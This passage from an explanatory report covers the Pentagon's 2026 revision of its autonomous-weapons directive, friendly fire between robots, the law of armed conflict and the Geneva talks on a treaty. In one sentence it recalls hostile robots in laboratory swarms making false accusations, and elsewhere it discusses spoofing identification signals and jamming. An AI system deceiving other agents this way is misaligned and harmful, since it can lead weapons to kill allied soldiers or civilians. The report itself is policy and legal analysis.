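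On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It also ordered annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the first fixed revision cycle since the original directive of 2012. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

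A few searches of material published up to early December 2026 found no report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known. Nobody has confirmed that it is still in force. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but the notice may not become public immediately.

A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing it (Gallego, 2026). An enemy could do so with false accusations like those that hostile robots made in the laboratory swarms. If such an incident killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might restrict American bases or flights on its territory, which could help the enemy far more than the direct damage. The letter is a warning and does not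 show that the revision weakens any safeguard. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable".

Other Pentagon documents from 2026 favour speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future.

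A memorandum on counter-drone weapons has a more immediate effect. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but the risk can change with the number of friendly drones nearby, even if the weapon stays the same. Suppose a laser's operators mistake one friendly drone in 100 for an enemy. They would make about 7 such mistakes a year at a base where two friendly drones fly each day, and about 180 at a base where 50 do. The busier base could rely on the quieter one's review unless someone treats the extra traffic as a material change. The memorandum does not change the existing procedures for using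 these weapons.

Written safeguards also depend on the people who apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The survey also measured the projects against a 2021 Pentagon memo rather than the directive, which separately requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests.

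A new command could make it easier to agree on one way for robots to identify each other. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The deadlines she reports cover the command's commander, careers in robotics and buying powers, but not identification.

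### Friendly fire in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, mainly governs how each side in a war treats its enemies and people outside the fighting. Attackers have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes in its report on the Geneva talks that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons.

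Hitting one's own side by mistake does not in itself violate the laws of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a robot on the same side is not an adversary. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules. Armies deal with friendly fire through their own discipline, rules of engagement and criminal law. A soldier who carelessly shoots a comrade may face a court martial, but not normally a war crimes charge.

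When A fires on B because A's software has classified B as an enemy, the law still requires the people responsible for A to take the same precautions for civilians near B as in any other attack. The protocol also requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. But this check only separates military objects from civilian ones, and B is an armed military machine whichever side owns it.

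It is a stretch to read the duty to verify a target as including a duty to check whose it is, because the definition of a military objective belongs to rules about attacks on an adversary. A lawyer could still argue for that reading on the grounds that something is a military objective only if destroying it brings a definite military advantage, and that an army gains none by destroying its own robot.

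Failures to identify peers could also serve as evidence in a legal review. If a robot cannot tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one, reviewers have reason to doubt that it can tell a soldier's car from a civilian's. But a robot can have one ability without the other. A robot that relies on encrypted replies might spare every peer and still shoot a farmer's tractor, which cannot reply. Reviewers who considered only the danger to civilians could approve a robot that recognises tractors perfectly but might shoot a peer whose transponder has failed.

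The law does little to protect identification signals from spoofing. The protocol forbids an army to use the enemy's flags, emblems or uniforms while attacking. This ban would probably cover a drone with the enemy's national markings on its wings, but probably not a relayed IFF reply or a copied patch of colour.

### What the Geneva conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Before the 2026 conference, a group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

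The convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), ended in the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Anews, his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

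The Geneva talks may produce a treaty or something much weaker. The United States has already issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

Anews reports that the future instrument would deal with how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures". It does not give the experts' wording on limits of area and duration, deactivation, or how weapons interact with one another. An instrument based on humanitarian law would share that law's focus on civilians, so it would probably protect peer robots only as a side effect. The other measures could include a rule on friendly forces, but no official or campaigner Anews quotes asks for one.

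### The arguments over a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Its main reason is that a user who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will find it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

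The first ban could cover a robot if nobody can predict how it will respond to a friendly machine. The second would protect people but still permit weapons that fire only at machines, which are the weapons most likely to hit another robot. The Pentagon's exemptions for materiel targets leave the same gap, although they serve a quite different purpose.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Meaningful control would help robots that cannot reliably identify one another if it gave a person enough time and independent information to reject a wrong target. A person who only pressed a button could do little more than the Patriot crew could in 2003.

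In October 2026, 163 states also backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty during the November conference. Far fewer countries, about 30 according to the Congressional Research Service, have called for a pre-emptive ban on all autonomous weapons. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

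The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments that see no need for new rules argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. The United States does not support a ban, and in a 2018 paper it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. American officials have also said that they may have to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do. Anews does not report Russia's reasons. A treaty that required a person to verify each target could forbid weapons like Russia's V2U.

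The claim about accuracy could also apply to peers. But the American paper describes what automation can do in general, and tests that include friendly machines would still be needed to show that a particular weapon can do it.

Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as another forum if states fail to reach consensus in Geneva. The Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main military powers might stay out.

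The military argument for autonomy is strongest where an enemy jams communications. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may fail. A remotely piloted drone that loses its signal usually fails its mission, so an enemy can use jamming to limit which drones work for an army without autonomous weapons. Fibre-optic drones also withstand jamming and keep a person in control, but they can fly only as far as their cable reaches.

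Jamming can also block IFF replies, position reports and orders to hold fire. A robot is therefore least able to identify a peer in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. This does not defeat the argument for autonomy in a drone sent into an area with no friendly forces, but the argument is much weaker for two armed robots that share a gate.
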